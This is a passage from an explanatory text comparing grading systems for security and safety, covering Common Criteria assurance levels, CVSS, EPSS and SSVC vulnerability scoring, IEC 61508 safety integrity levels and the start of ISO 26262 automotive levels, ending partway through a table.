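In the 1990s, North American and European governments set out to merge their criteria. The American draft *Federal Criteria for Information Technology Security* (NIST and NSA, 1992) had a volume on developing *Protection Profiles*. The merged criteria, called the Common Criteria, included these profiles and became an international standard in 1999. A Protection Profile specifies what a type of product, such as an operating system or a smart card, must do, the environment it must do it in, and usually the threats it must counter. A Security Target does the same for a particular product.

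An Evaluation Assurance Level, or EAL, records how thoroughly evaluators checked the claims. The current levels, as the Common Criteria (2022) define them, include a grade from 1 to 5 for vulnerability analysis, the part of the evaluation in which evaluators look for weaknesses and try to exploit them:

| Level | Short description | Vulnerability analysis | Attackers the product should resist |
|---|---|---|---|
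| EAL1 | Functionally tested | 1 | Basic |
| EAL2 | Structurally tested | 2 | Basic |
| EAL3 | Methodically tested and checked | 2 | Basic |
| EAL4 | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed | 3 | Enhanced-basic |
| EAL5 | Semi-formally designed and tested | 4 | Moderate |
| EAL6 | Semi-formally verified design and tested | 5 | High |
| EAL7 | Formally verified design and tested | 5 | High |

Evaluators grade an attack by adding up points for the time, skill, equipment, inside knowledge and access it needs. A slow attack with cheap tools can therefore get the same grade as a quick one with expensive tools.

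An EAL combines up to 26 families of evidence, including vulnerability analysis, design documents, user guides, testing and the security of the maker's offices. Each EAL sets a minimum for every family it uses, so it is a cumulative checklist like the Orange Book classes, but it covers only evidence. EAL3 requires better testing and development controls than EAL2, but it doesn't require the product to resist stronger attackers.

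An EAL describes how thoroughly a product was checked, so the same product can receive a higher one without becoming more secure. Microsoft explained to customers that Australia's scheme had certified Windows Vista and Windows Server 2008 at EAL1 while an American evaluation at a higher level was still under way. Microsoft's *Windows Vista and Windows Server 2008 are Common Criteria Certified at EAL4+* later announced the result of the American evaluation.

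### What EAL4 meant for Windows 2000

In October 2002, Windows 2000 received a certificate at EAL4, three levels below the highest. Microsoft (2002) called this the result of a "multiyear, multimillion-dollar commitment", and its press release quoted John Pescatore, an analyst at the research company Gartner, who thought certification to "these high levels" should be a top criterion for buying software. A Microsoft executive claimed "the highest level of security evaluation with the broadest set of real-world scenarios" of any operating system.

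The evaluators had checked Windows against the *Controlled Access Protection Profile* (1999), which the National Security Agency had derived from class C2 of the Orange Book. The agency wrote the profile for a "non-hostile and well-managed" group of users who might breach security by accident or make casual attempts to do so, and said it was not for places that needed protection from determined, well-funded attackers. Any other computers on the network had to be under the same management and follow the same security rules, which rules out most of the internet. The profile named no explicit threats. It required only EAL3, so Microsoft had provided more evidence than it needed to.

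In *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, Jonathan Shapiro, a security researcher at Johns Hopkins University, wrote that the profile meant customers should not connect the computer to the internet, use email on it, or install software from anyone they did not trust completely. He argued that a buyer learns nothing useful from an EAL without its profile. In his example, a program that very reliably paints the screen red could earn EAL4 and still be useless to a customer who needs it painted black.

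Some of Shapiro's other criticisms went too far. He wrote that evaluators inspected essentially none of the code at EAL4. But Jarvis (2004) pointed out in *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation* that the Common Criteria (1999), the version then in force, required them to analyse a subset of it. The *Validation Report* (2002) from the National Information Assurance Partnership, the American body that oversaw the evaluation, also assumed less trustworthy users than the profile did. It described the setting as relatively benign but expected that users might try to get around the controls. Shapiro acknowledged that Microsoft had used the most complete standard profile for operating systems, and that commercial Unix-based systems were no better, though he considered them harder to penetrate.

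His main point still holds after these corrections, and the definition of the level supports it. In 1999, EAL4 required resistance only to attackers with "low attack potential". The certificate therefore gave little assurance against determined attackers for two separate reasons, and fixing this would have required both a profile that covered the threats it left out and a higher level that made evaluators attack the product harder.

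Jarvis blamed the misreading on the people who compared products by EAL alone, since anyone could look up the Security Target. This is a fair defence of the Common Criteria as a technical framework, but a less convincing one of how the level works in a market, because, as Shapiro noted, most customers lack the expertise to assess their own needs or the products. Even the praise from Pescatore, who advised companies on security for a living, was for the levels.

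In *Windows 2000 declared secure*, a post to a mailing list, Shapiro (2002) complained of "grade inflation" in the wording of the levels, with terms such as "moderate" risk. He attributed it to fears that people would think assurance was impossibly difficult. The security specialist Adam Shostack replied that businesses considered EAL4 products good enough for serious use. Shapiro agreed that businesses believed this, but thought the record of break-ins showed they were wrong.

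### The plus in EAL4+

The full grade for Windows 2000 was "EAL4+". A plus means the product meets all the requirements of its level and exceeds them in at least one family of evidence. There is no minus, because a product that falls short in one family cannot claim the level.

For Windows 2000, the plus stood for "systematic flaw remediation", which covers how a maker handles reports of flaws and gets the corrections to users. No EAL includes flaw remediation, so a maker can get credit for it only through a plus. This credit is useful evidence about what will happen after someone finds a flaw, but it doesn't make the product harder to attack.

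An EAL4+ rating can mean quite different things. The European rules for digital identity wallets, which Lexaris reproduces, require the hardware that guards a wallet's cryptographic keys to pass an EAL4 evaluation with vulnerability analysis comparable to grade 5, which is otherwise part of EAL6 and EAL7. A device that met this requirement would be rated EAL4+, like Windows 2000, but its evaluators would have tested it against much stronger attackers.

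Buyers can tell from the plus that the number leaves something out, but they have to read further to find out what. sec-certs' *Microsoft Windows 2000 Professional, Server, and Advanced Server with SP3 and Q326886*, an entry in a public database of certificates, gives the code for flaw remediation next to the plus. The code makes the grade much more informative, at least for people who know what it means.

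### From levels to exact conformance

The American scheme eventually stopped certifying products by assurance level. It now requires *exact conformance* with an approved Protection Profile, meaning the Security Target contains the profile's requirements and adds only options the profile allows. The profile also describes the tests for that type of product, so the result is a pass or a fail. A product that claims exact conformance cannot have a plus either.

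Protection profiles make products easier to compare because firewalls that pass the same profile have met the same requirements in similar tests. By contrast, different laboratories may have tested two EAL4 firewalls against different claims. A profile can also specify tests for the attacks that firewalls face, instead of requiring more evidence of every kind.

Exact conformance avoids a misleading number but gives up most of the ranking, because a pass shows only that a product reached the minimum. A maker that does much better than the profile requires gets no credit for it, which is what the National Research Council disliked about the Orange Book. The one-way device would again have a problem if nobody had written a profile for such devices.

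International agreements moved in the same direction. Until 2014, the countries that use the Common Criteria recognised one another's certificates up to EAL4. Since then, they have generally recognised them only up to EAL2, unless the evaluation follows a profile that an international group developed. A maker can still pay for an EAL4 evaluation without such a profile, but other countries don't have to accept the evidence beyond EAL2.

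The 2022 edition was meant to cover the new ways people had come to use the standard, according to the Common Criteria organisation's transition guidance, and it has a new part on how to specify evaluation methods. atsec's *CC 2022 Transition* (2024), a summary from a testing laboratory, gives 31 December 2026 as the last day for starting exact-conformance evaluations under the older version. The assurance levels remain in Part 5 of the 2022 edition, and iTeh's *EN ISO/IEC 15408-5:2026* (2026) lists a new European edition of that part from May 2026.

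### Europe's return to two levels

The European Union's Common Criteria scheme, adopted in 2024 and applied since February 2025, has only two levels. Under Article 4 of Regulation 2024/482, a certificate is "substantial" if the product's vulnerability analysis was at grade 1 or 2, and "high" if it was at grade 3, 4 or 5. EAL1 to EAL3 without a plus are therefore substantial, and EAL4 to EAL7 are high.

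Basing the level on one family of evidence tells most buyers more of what they want to know than an average or a minimum across 26 families would. The European Commission (2025) defines the level by how much evaluators did to determine whether anyone could exploit the product's weaknesses in its operating environment. A product therefore cannot reach the high level with excellent documents and a weak search for vulnerabilities.

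The other families still matter, because evaluators need them to do a thorough vulnerability analysis. For grade 3, for example, evaluators need access to the product's design and code. The European Commission argues that the five grades therefore include the main evidence the analysis depends on. If so, the single level loses less information than it seems to, because the families are designed to rise together.

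The dividing line is harder to justify, because a product at grade 3 has to resist only "enhanced-basic" attackers, the second of four strengths, yet gets the same label as a product at grade 5. An ordinary operating system at EAL4 could therefore be labelled "high", like the chip that protects a digital wallet. The wallet rules avoid this problem by specifying the grade.

The two labels also leave out what the product does and which threats its maker considered, as EAL4 did for Windows 2000. The scheme requires applicants to document the intended use and its risks separately, so that the certification body can judge whether the level is suitable. For Windows 2000, that step might have raised the question of whether customers would connect it to the internet. But a buyer who sees only the word "high" will not learn which use and risks the applicant documented.

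### Cost, delay and flaws in certified products

Certificates can arrive late in a product's life. Windows 2000 went on sale in February 2000 and got its certificate about 32 months later. Vista also took about 32 months to get its EAL4+ certificate, which came in September 2009, a month before Windows 7 replaced it. Evaluation may not have caused all of this delay, since the maker decides when to start, but a buyer who insisted on the certificate would have had to use old software.

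A certificate also applies to a particular version. The Windows 2000 certificate covered the system with its third service pack and one further fix, so anyone who installed later security updates was no longer using exactly what the evaluators had tested. sec-certs lists the certificate as valid until September 2012, so it kept its plus for handling flaws for more than two years after Microsoft stopped providing security updates for Windows 2000 in July 2010. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) revised the EU scheme's rules on keeping certificates current and on certifying a series of related products, but it is too early to tell whether this reduces the problem.

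Certifiers can document their work in detail. The report on Windows 2000 describes how evaluators ran Microsoft's whole automated test suite on five configurations and wrote further tests for areas they thought the suite had missed. The report is good evidence that the checks took place, but it doesn't show whether they made the product safer, and it states that it is not a government endorsement.

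There is less independent evidence, and it is less favourable. In 2006, the US Government Accountability Office found that the American scheme lacked performance measures and had difficulty showing how much evaluation improved products. In 2024, the security researcher Thomas Roche reported a flaw in a cryptographic library used in chips made by Infineon. An attacker with physical access to a chip could recover a secret key by measuring the chip's emissions during a calculation. The flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years, through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the highest levels.

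That is a serious failure for evaluations meant to include strong attackers, but it doesn't show that the chips were less secure than uncertified ones. The attack needed special equipment and skill, and researchers probably examine certified chips more closely because the chips protect valuable secrets. Finding out whether certification helps would require comparing similar certified and uncertified products that had received about the same scrutiny. Testing the effect of the level would also require comparing products that met the same profile at different levels, and exact conformance has made these rarer.

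## Severity scores for software vulnerabilities

A security certificate grades a whole product. When someone later finds a flaw in the product, its maker and customers need to know how bad the flaw is and how soon to fix it. Most use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which belongs to FIRST, an American non-profit that supports computer security response teams. CVSS reduces a profile of the flaw to a number from 0 to 10, which also has a label in words. Scores of 9 or more count as Critical, those from 7 up to 9 as High, those from 4 up to 7 as Medium, and anything lower but above 0 as Low.

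The version 4.0 specification of FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023) requires anyone who publishes a score to publish the profile with it. Readers can therefore look up what the number leaves out, which they often cannot do with a safety level.

### Two flaws that both score 7.5

In CVSS version 3.1, which is still widely used, an analyst answers eight questions about a flaw. The table compares two flaws that an attacker can exploit over the network, one that only leaks data and one that only stops a service. The numbers are the weights the standard gives each answer.

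| Question | Leak-only flaw | Outage-only flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Where can the attacker be? | Anywhere on the network (0.85) | Anywhere on the network (0.85) |
| How complex is the attack? | Low complexity (0.77) | Low complexity (0.77) |
| What privileges does the attacker need? | None (0.85) | None (0.85) |
| Does a user have to do something? | No (0.85) | No (0.85) |
| Does the harm spread beyond the flawed component's own area of control ("scope")? | No | No |
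| Loss of confidentiality (*C*) | High (0.56) | None (0) |
| Loss of integrity (*I*) | None (0) | None (0) |
| Loss of availability (*A*) | None (0) | High (0.56) |

The formula, which the US National Vulnerability Database sets out in NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Equations*, adds a score for how easy the flaw is to exploit to a score for its impact. For both flaws, the first part is:

exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887

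The three kinds of loss are combined symmetrically, so it makes no difference which of them is High:

combined loss = 1 − (1 − *C*)(1 − *I*)(1 − *A*) = 1 − 0.44 = 0.56

impact = 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.595

The total is 7.482, which rounds up to 7.5 and is rated High. A flaw that only let attackers corrupt data would get the same score. The eight questions allow 2,592 profiles, but there are only 101 possible scores, so many different profiles must get the same score.

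Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in OpenSSL, is of the first kind. Many websites use OpenSSL to encrypt their traffic, and the flaw let attackers read parts of a server's memory, including its private keys. *CVE-2014-0160* (2014), a database entry for Heartbleed, gives the same two parts as the calculation, rounded to 3.9 and 3.6.

People repairing the damage need to know whether a vulnerability leaks data or causes an outage. A company can recover from an outage by installing the fix and restarting the service, but after Heartbleed, companies had to install the fix and also replace any keys that attackers might already have copied. The order of repairs can also differ between organisations. An archive of medical records should probably fix a leak first, while an emergency call centre should fix an outage first.

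CVSS allows for this through optional *environmental* questions, which an organisation answers about its own systems. Under FIRST's specification for version 3.1, the archive could multiply the weight for confidentiality by 1.5 and halve the weight for availability. The leak would then score 9.3, or Critical, and the outage 5.7, or Medium. The call centre could do the reverse. The published profile contains enough information to separate the two flaws, but someone at the organisation has to answer the environmental questions.

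### Arithmetic on ordinal grades

In *Towards Improving CVSS* (2018), Jonathan Spring and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute objected to the CVSS formula. None, Low and High are ordinal grades with no set distance between them, but the formula replaces them with 0, 0.22 and 0.56, then multiplies and adds the numbers. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023), Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues quote the complaint by Spring's group that the formula is not "empirically or theoretically justified".

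A small change to the weights can reverse the ranking of two flaws, even if the grades keep their order. Suppose a third flaw is as easy to exploit as the first two but causes a Low loss of all three kinds. Its combined loss is 1 − 0.78³ = 0.525, so it scores 7.3 and ranks below the leak-only flaw. If Low had a weight of 0.25 instead of 0.22, the third flaw would score 7.6 and rank above the leak-only flaw.

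The weights did, however, have a basis in expert judgement, which the formula reproduced quite well. A draft of *Measuring the CVSS Base Score Equation*, a study by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, compared CVSS scores with the nearest set of scores that fully agreed with the recorded opinions of the system's maintainers. The average difference was 0.13 points and the largest was 0.40. But the draft also put the acceptable deviation at 0.20 points, which equals the gap between 7.5 and 7.3 in the example. Agreement with the maintainers is also not evidence that flaws with higher scores do more damage.

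### Expert rankings in version 4.0

Version 4.0, released in November 2023, replaced the formula with a ranking. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) describes how a committee of more than 30 members developed it:

1. The committee sorted about 15 million possible profiles, including the optional answers, into 270 groups of similar severity.
2. Experts compared profiles from different groups and judged which was more severe.
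3. Elo, the method that ranks chess players by the results of their games, turned these comparisons into a single order.
4. Five members marked where Medium, High and Critical should begin, and the committee averaged their answers.
5. The committee fitted the groups into the scores available under each word, such as 7.0 to 8.9 for High.
6. A small adjustment separates profiles within a group, so that a change to any answer normally changes the score.

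This largely answers the objection about arithmetic. Experts compared whole profiles, so nobody had to decide in advance how many Low losses equal a High one, and the experts could consider how the answers interact. The new version also replaced the scope question with separate grades for the harm to other systems. It split attack complexity in two, because under the old question an attack that had to defeat built-in defences received the same penalty as one that only needed lucky timing.

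The scores still have no unit. In chess, a lead of 100 Elo points means that a player should win about 64% of games, counting a draw as half a win. Between two groups of flaws, such a lead predicts how often an expert would call the higher-rated group more severe, not how much more severe it is. If every expert agreed that one group was very slightly worse than another, the gap in Elo points would be large. Fitting the groups into a fixed range of scores also distorts the gaps.

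The leak-only and outage-only flaws also remain tied. Each has one High loss and no others, so they fall in the same group, and they get the same adjustment because they are equally far below that group's most severe profiles. A better ranking method cannot separate two flaws that experts consider equally severe in general but that matter differently to different organisations.

CERT/CC, the vulnerability team at the institute where Spring and colleagues worked, has published its own version of the new system as a set of decision tables. The tables produce a rating in words, from Low to Critical, and the team provides no numerical score.

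### Severity and risk

Carnegie Mellon's researchers also argued that too many organisations use the basic score, without the optional answers, to decide how much risk a flaw poses to them, according to TechTarget's *CERT/CC's Art Manion says CVSS scoring needs to be replaced*. FIRST replies that the basic score measures severity and that nobody should use it alone to assess risk. The score assumes a reasonable worst case and ignores whether anyone is attacking the flaw and what the affected computer does. Users should add that information themselves. Version 4.0 labels scores to show whether they have, with "CVSS-B" for the basic score and "CVSS-BTE" for one that includes threats and the environment.

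The distinction is correct, but many users do not follow it. Wunder and colleagues surveyed 196 professionals who score flaws and found that 59% used CVSS to decide which flaws to fix first and 56% used it in risk assessments. Only 55% used the optional scores at work. Public databases typically provide only the basic score, because they don't have information about a particular company's computers.

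Some rules depend on the score too. FIRST's guide to version 3.1 cites the payment card industry's standard, under which a system does not comply if it has a flaw that scores 4.0 or more. A shop and its auditor can easily apply a fixed limit without arguing about what an attacker might do. But the limit uses a measure of severity to make a decision about risk, despite the manual's advice.

### How consistently professionals score flaws

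A published profile is useful only if its entries are reliable. Wunder and colleagues gave each of 196 participants four real flaws to score with version 3.1. They chose common kinds of flaw and focused on questions experts had called difficult, so their results probably overstate disagreement across all the questions.

Participants disagreed most about scope. About 60% said the harm stayed within the component's own area and 40% said it spread, and these proportions hardly changed between flaws. One participant compared asking ten people about scope to ten coin tosses. For a flaw that plants malicious code on a web page, the official answer is that a user has to do something, because someone has to visit the page, and 58% of participants gave that answer.

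These disagreements can change a score considerably. If an analyst decides that the harm from the leak-only flaw spreads to other components, its score rises from 7.5 to 8.6. If she decides instead that a user has to take part in the attack, the score falls from 7.5 to 6.5, which is rated Medium.

Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored two of the same flaws again, and 68% of them changed the severity word for at least one. The word changed in 43% of the 118 repeated ratings. Years of experience with CVSS made no measurable difference. People who consulted the official documents while scoring did better, but about 30% of the main sample had never read them.

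Version 4.0 removed the question about scope and now distinguishes a user who merely visits a page from one who has to take a deliberate step. Both changes address problems found in the survey, but the survey ended before the new version came out, so it can't show whether scores have become more consistent. Despite these problems, 80% of participants found CVSS useful. One liked "the questions it asks" but disliked the scoring, which is a good argument for keeping the profile even if the score is changed or dropped.

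### EPSS and the probability of exploitation

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), also from FIRST, estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw somewhere in the next 30 days. A machine-learning model compares the flaw with past cases, using information such as its age, the software's maker, its CVSS answers and whether working attack code is public. The estimates change daily. CVELogic's *CVE-2014-0160* lists a probability of 94.45% for Heartbleed in September 2025, more than eleven years after its discovery.

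Unlike a severity score, a probability has a meaningful scale. If 100 flaws each have a 2% chance of being exploited in the next month, attackers should exploit about two of them, but 100 severity scores of 7.5 give no such estimate. Probabilities can also be converted to other periods. Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues (2026), in *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge*, convert a 30-day probability *p* to a one-year probability with the formula 1 − (1 − *p*)^(365/30), so 1% a month becomes about 11.5% a year. The formula assumes that the monthly probability stays constant, which they call naive.

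EPSS does not measure the harm an attack would do, and a flaw that attackers rarely use may still be the one they use against a particular target. Hellsten and colleagues studied a reconstruction of the Ukrainian power network that hackers attacked in 2015. Substation equipment gets very low EPSS scores because criminals find it hard to make money from attacking it, so a low score offers little reassurance to a power company worried about a hostile state.

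### SSVC and the choice of an action

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which Carnegie Mellon introduced in 2019, assigns each vulnerability an action instead of a number. The version used by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, has a decision tree of four questions that leads to one of four actions. *Track* and *Track\** mean fixing the flaw on the normal schedule, with closer monitoring for *Track\**. *Attend* means fixing it sooner and telling supervisors, and *Act* means fixing it as soon as possible and involving the organisation's leaders. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) describes the four questions in detail.

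GCVE (2014), a public record of Heartbleed, includes CISA's answers to the first three questions:

| Question | Possible answers | Heartbleed |
|---|---|---|
| Are attackers exploiting it? | No evidence, public example of an attack, active | Active |
| Can attackers automate the early steps of an attack? | No, yes | Yes |
| How much control or information do they gain? | Partial, total | Partial |
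| How much would an attack affect the organisation's mission and the public's well-being? | Low, medium, high | Depends on the organisation |

A lookup table combines two grades to give the last answer. A hobby club's website and a hospital system have the same flaw, with a CVSS score of 7.5 and the same EPSS probability. The website is not essential to anything and an attack on it would hardly affect the public, so its answer is low and the tree ends in Attend. The hospital system is essential to treating patients, so its answer is high and the tree ends in Act.

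SSVC is also an aggregation rule, and it still discards information by reducing 36 possible combinations of answers to four actions. The leak-only and outage-only flaws could both count as "partial", and only the last question could lead an organisation to treat them differently. But each level is an action, so nobody has to work out what to do about a score of 7.5. The work is also easy to divide, because CISA can answer the first three questions once for everyone, and an organisation can answer the fourth once for each of its systems.

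### Four methods on the same 600 flaws

Koscinski and colleagues compared CVSS, EPSS, CISA's SSVC and the Exploitability Index, a prediction tool that two of them had built, on 600 flaws that Microsoft disclosed between April and July 2024. The four rankings had little in common, with only five flaws appearing in the top 100 of all four. Chance alone would have produced about one if each list had held exactly 100 flaws, but ties made some lists much longer, so five may be no better than chance.

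Koscinski and colleagues point out that the methods answer different questions, about how dangerous a flaw is, whether attackers will soon use it, and what to do. If severity and likelihood are separate properties, low agreement between the methods is expected, so it is weaker evidence against them than it seems. It does mean that a company cannot substitute one method for another.

The ties are a more serious problem for CVSS. So many flaws had the same score that its "top 20" contained 198. Attackers were known to have exploited 13 of the 600 flaws, and CVSS gave 12 of those at least 7.0. However, it put more than half of all 600 flaws in its top three bands, so a security team that followed it would have had hundreds of others to fix.

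EPSS appeared to do badly. It gave only one of the 13 exploited flaws a probability above 10%, and had not yet scored three of them. Koscinski and colleagues also checked 1,226 flaws from CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. Before they entered the catalogue, only 19.9% of these flaws had reached a probability of 50% in any monthly snapshot, and 22.4% had no score.

The missing scores are a weakness, but a 50% threshold is too strict for a rare event. If a forecaster gives each of 1,000 flaws a 10% chance of being exploited and attackers exploit 100 of them, the forecasts are perfectly calibrated, though none is near 50%. A better test would be whether the exploited flaws ranked above the others, and how many unexploited flaws a team would have to fix to reach them.

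SSVC looked best when the researchers assumed a medium effect on the organisation's mission and the public. It assigned Act to only eight flaws, all of which attackers had exploited, and Attend to the other five exploited flaws. But the scorers had marked exploitation as "active" whenever a flaw was in CISA's catalogue, and the study used the same catalogue to determine which flaws attackers had exploited. The result therefore shows that the tree responds to known attacks, but doesn't show whether it can anticipate new ones. The ratings also depend heavily on the organisation's own answer. When the researchers changed the assumed effect from medium to high, more than half of the flaws rose above Track.

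### Choosing what to fix first

The number of recorded flaws has grown much faster than people's ability to assess them by hand. Clubic's "Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025" (November 2026) reported more than 100,000 by mid-November. The security company VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%. Participants in Wunder and colleagues' study took a median of five minutes to score a flaw. At that rate, scoring 100,000 flaws once would take over 8,000 hours.

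Organisations fix a median of 15% of their open flaws each month, according to Sophos' *Prioritizing patching*. Suppose a company has 10,000 open flaws and can fix 1,500 of them this month. If attackers use 1.4% of the open flaws, the company needs to include those 140 in the 1,500 it fixes. Choosing at random would catch about 21 of them. Now suppose that CVSS rates half of the 10,000 flaws High or Critical, including 12 in every 13 of those that attackers use, which is about how well it performed on Microsoft's flaws. Choosing at random among these 5,000 would catch about 39 of the 140 and still miss more than 100.

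When there is too much to fix, evidence about exploitation is therefore the most useful addition. A decision tree works best for flaws that attackers are already using, because it needs no forecast and takes the organisation's situation into account. It is less useful for the thousands of flaws that remain in Track, since it gives them all the same priority. A probability can rank those. In this example, EPSS would only have to put more than 39 of the 140 into its top 15% to beat CVSS. A company with unusual enemies or dangerous equipment should also give extra weight to the harm an attack could do.

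Few teams could read 10,000 full CVSS profiles to decide where to start, but a profile is useful later, when someone has to choose a remedy. It shows whether to replace keys or prepare a backup service, and whether blocking network access would help until a fix is ready.

This order of work is a reasonable inference from the studies, but none of them tested it. Koscinski and colleagues compared rankings with a list of known attacks, and Hellsten and colleagues compared methods on a model of one network. Three of the six researchers in the Hellsten study worked for Lockheed Martin, which makes one of the methods they compared. A direct test would be to follow similar organisations that used different methods and count how many were broken into through a flaw they had chosen to fix later.

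## Safety integrity levels and risk matrices

Engineers who design emergency shutdown systems or railway signals need a safety grade before they start, whereas a CVSS score grades a flaw that someone has already found. The engineers' grade determines how reliable the system has to be and how carefully they have to build it. Many of them use the *safety integrity levels*, or SILs, of IEC 61508, a standard that the International Electrotechnical Commission first published in 1998.

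### Four levels with failure rates

A safety integrity level (SIL) belongs to a safety function, which is a particular job such as closing a valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high. Engineers estimate the risk without the function and decide how much risk is tolerable. The difference between the two determines the level. Suppose the pressure rises dangerously once every 10 years, and the owner will accept one burst in 5,000 years. The valve must then fail no more than once in every 500 times it is needed, so the function is SIL 2.

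| Level | Needed at most once a year: chance of failing when needed | Needed more often or all the time: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The figures in the last column are 10,000 times smaller because a year has roughly 10,000 hours, as the safety consultant Redmill (2000) explains in *Understanding the Use, Misuse and Abuse of Safety Integrity Levels*. IEC sets no targets beyond SIL 4 because it considers that level the limit of what fairly complex electronics can currently achieve.

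Unlike the levels that AI developers use, SILs have steps of a known size, with each level allowing a tenth as many dangerous failures as the one below. But they measure only one property, the rate of dangerous failures. A low failure rate doesn't guarantee a quick recovery, which matters for Redmill's example of an emergency communications link, where short interruptions may do no harm but a long one could be disastrous. Redmill also points out that a safety system can create hazards of its own. A fire suppression system could suffocate people by going off when there is no fire, and engineers who consider only whether it responds to real fires will miss this.

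### Worn parts and design errors

The failure rates in the table suit parts that wear out or break at random. An engineer can test a thousand relays, count the failures and estimate a rate. In their university slides *Chapter 2. Concepts and Requirements*, Lundteigen and Rausand link the table to random hardware failures.

A design error is present from the start and causes a failure whenever the right circumstances arise. Engineers call such failures *systematic*. Software doesn't wear out, so all its faults are of this kind. The IEC prescribes methods of design, testing and review to deal with them, with stricter requirements at higher safety integrity levels.

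The second edition of IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010) states that the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified", but it allows a developer who has met all the requirements to claim the target failure rate for the whole function. "SIL 3" can therefore mean both that someone has calculated a low enough failure rate for the relays and that the programmers have used the methods listed for SIL 3.

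The second edition also introduced a separate grade for protection against design errors, called *systematic capability*, which runs from SC 1 to SC 4. PR electronics' *SIL Part 3*, a guide from a company that sells certified devices, lists it as one of three criteria for achieving a SIL, along with the rate of random hardware failures and limits on the system's architecture. A design has to satisfy all three, so the lowest grade determines its SIL. A sensor that breaks rarely enough for SIL 3 but has a systematic capability of SC 2 is suitable only for functions up to SIL 2.

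According to IEC's entry for the third edition (2026), the new text clarifies the difference between the SIL a function requires and the systematic capability a product has achieved. Voting on the final proof closed on 13 November 2026, but the entry still lists the 2010 edition as the published one.

Redmill objected to advertising phrases like "a SIL 3 pump", because a safety integrity level belongs to a function in a particular plant, and a pump has no function until it is installed. The same pump could be safe in one plant and dangerous in another that also requires SIL 3.

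### The dispute over software

Redmill warns against concluding that a system is SIL 3 because the customer asked for SIL 3 and the developer followed the process for it. He takes this tempting but false argument from Hamilton and Rees. Following the process produces evidence, but usually not enough to show that the software meets the SIL 3 failure rate.

Peter Bishop, a software reliability researcher, tested the connection on a real project. Bishop (2005), in *SILs and Software*, used a formula that he and Robin Bloomfield had derived for the worst failure rate that a given number of remaining faults could cause. Suppose a program has *N* faults when realistic testing begins, and developers fix each fault the first time it causes a failure. After *T* hours of testing:

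failure rate ≤ *N* / (*eT*), where *e* ≈ 2.718

The project had 200,000 lines of new code and a development process that complied with SIL 1. The developers had found 800 faults, 25 of them dangerous, and Bishop estimated that one or two dangerous faults remained when final testing began. After 1,060 hours of this testing, the formula gives a guaranteed average of only 1,440 to 2,880 hours between dangerous failures, while SIL 1 requires at least 100,000. Bishop thought the true rate could be up to ten times better than the bound, which would still be well short of the SIL 1 requirement.

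The equipment then ran for 3,000 hours without a dangerous failure, and other safeguards in the plant made it safe enough for its purpose, but the level would have given a misleading idea of the software's failure rate. Bishop also noted that the same methods leave more faults in a larger program. A list of methods that ignores program size therefore cannot guarantee a failure rate. If the program had been 10,000 lines long instead of 200,000, he would have expected about 0.05 dangerous faults to remain, which would meet the SIL 1 target after 10,000 hours of testing.

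Testing can't fill the gap at the higher levels. In *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, Ladkin (2015) calculated how long software would have to run without failure to show, with 95% confidence, that it meets each level's target. The required time is about three times the shortest average time between failures that the level allows, because a program that only just missed the target would have a 5% chance (*e*⁻³) of running that long without failing. This comes to 300,000 hours (34 years) for SIL 1 and 300 million hours (about 34,000 years) for SIL 4.

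A company could run a thousand copies for 34 years instead, but the calculation also assumes that the company detects every failure and that future use will be exactly like past use. Ladkin describes software whose developer was certain that it did not depend on GPS signals. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working properly. Running it without a jammer nearby would not have revealed the problem, no matter how many hours it ran.

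IEC 61508 sets no numerical target for software on its own. But if a function is allowed to fail only once in 10 million hours and a fault in its program can make it fail, the program has to be at least that reliable. Ladkin had made this argument earlier and concluded that, for most software, the best available methods can demonstrate only SIL 1. Ladkin also argued in *IEC 61508 Weaknesses and Anomalies* (2013) that good programming methods are good at every level, so tables that require more of them at SIL 3 than at SIL 1 are misleading.

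Ladkin was less hostile to the levels themselves, because developers need some idea of how critical each component is. In an exchange that Morgan (2020) continues in *What do we know about software reliability?*, Ladkin called the general idea of systematic capability "sort of right", since software from a team that has used rigorous methods throughout deserves more trust. But he complained that assessors ask whether a team used a method without asking how or for what purpose.

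The critics are right about the numbers, but their evidence does not show that stricter methods are useless. Bishop thought the need to cut dangerous faults tenfold at each level partly justified the extra rigour. A software level is best understood as a grade of assurance, like the Common Criteria's EALs, which have no failure rates attached. This is why Bishop proposed giving it a separate name, and systematic capability comes close to what he wanted.

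### Severity, exposure and controllability

Carmakers adapted IEC 61508 into their own standard, ISO 26262, which appeared in 2011 and in a second edition in 2018. Its automotive safety integrity levels, or ASILs, run from A to D, with D the strictest. Engineers consider what would happen if a part of the car malfunctioned in a particular driving situation, and give the hazard three grades:

| Grade | Severity (S) | Exposure (E): share of driving time spent in the situation | Controllability (C): drivers who could avoid harm |
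|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Light or moderate injuries | Very rare | At least 99% |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Under 1% | 90% to 99% |
| 3 | Fatal, or survival uncertain | 1% to 10% | Under 90% |
| 4 | No such grade | Over 10% | No such grade |

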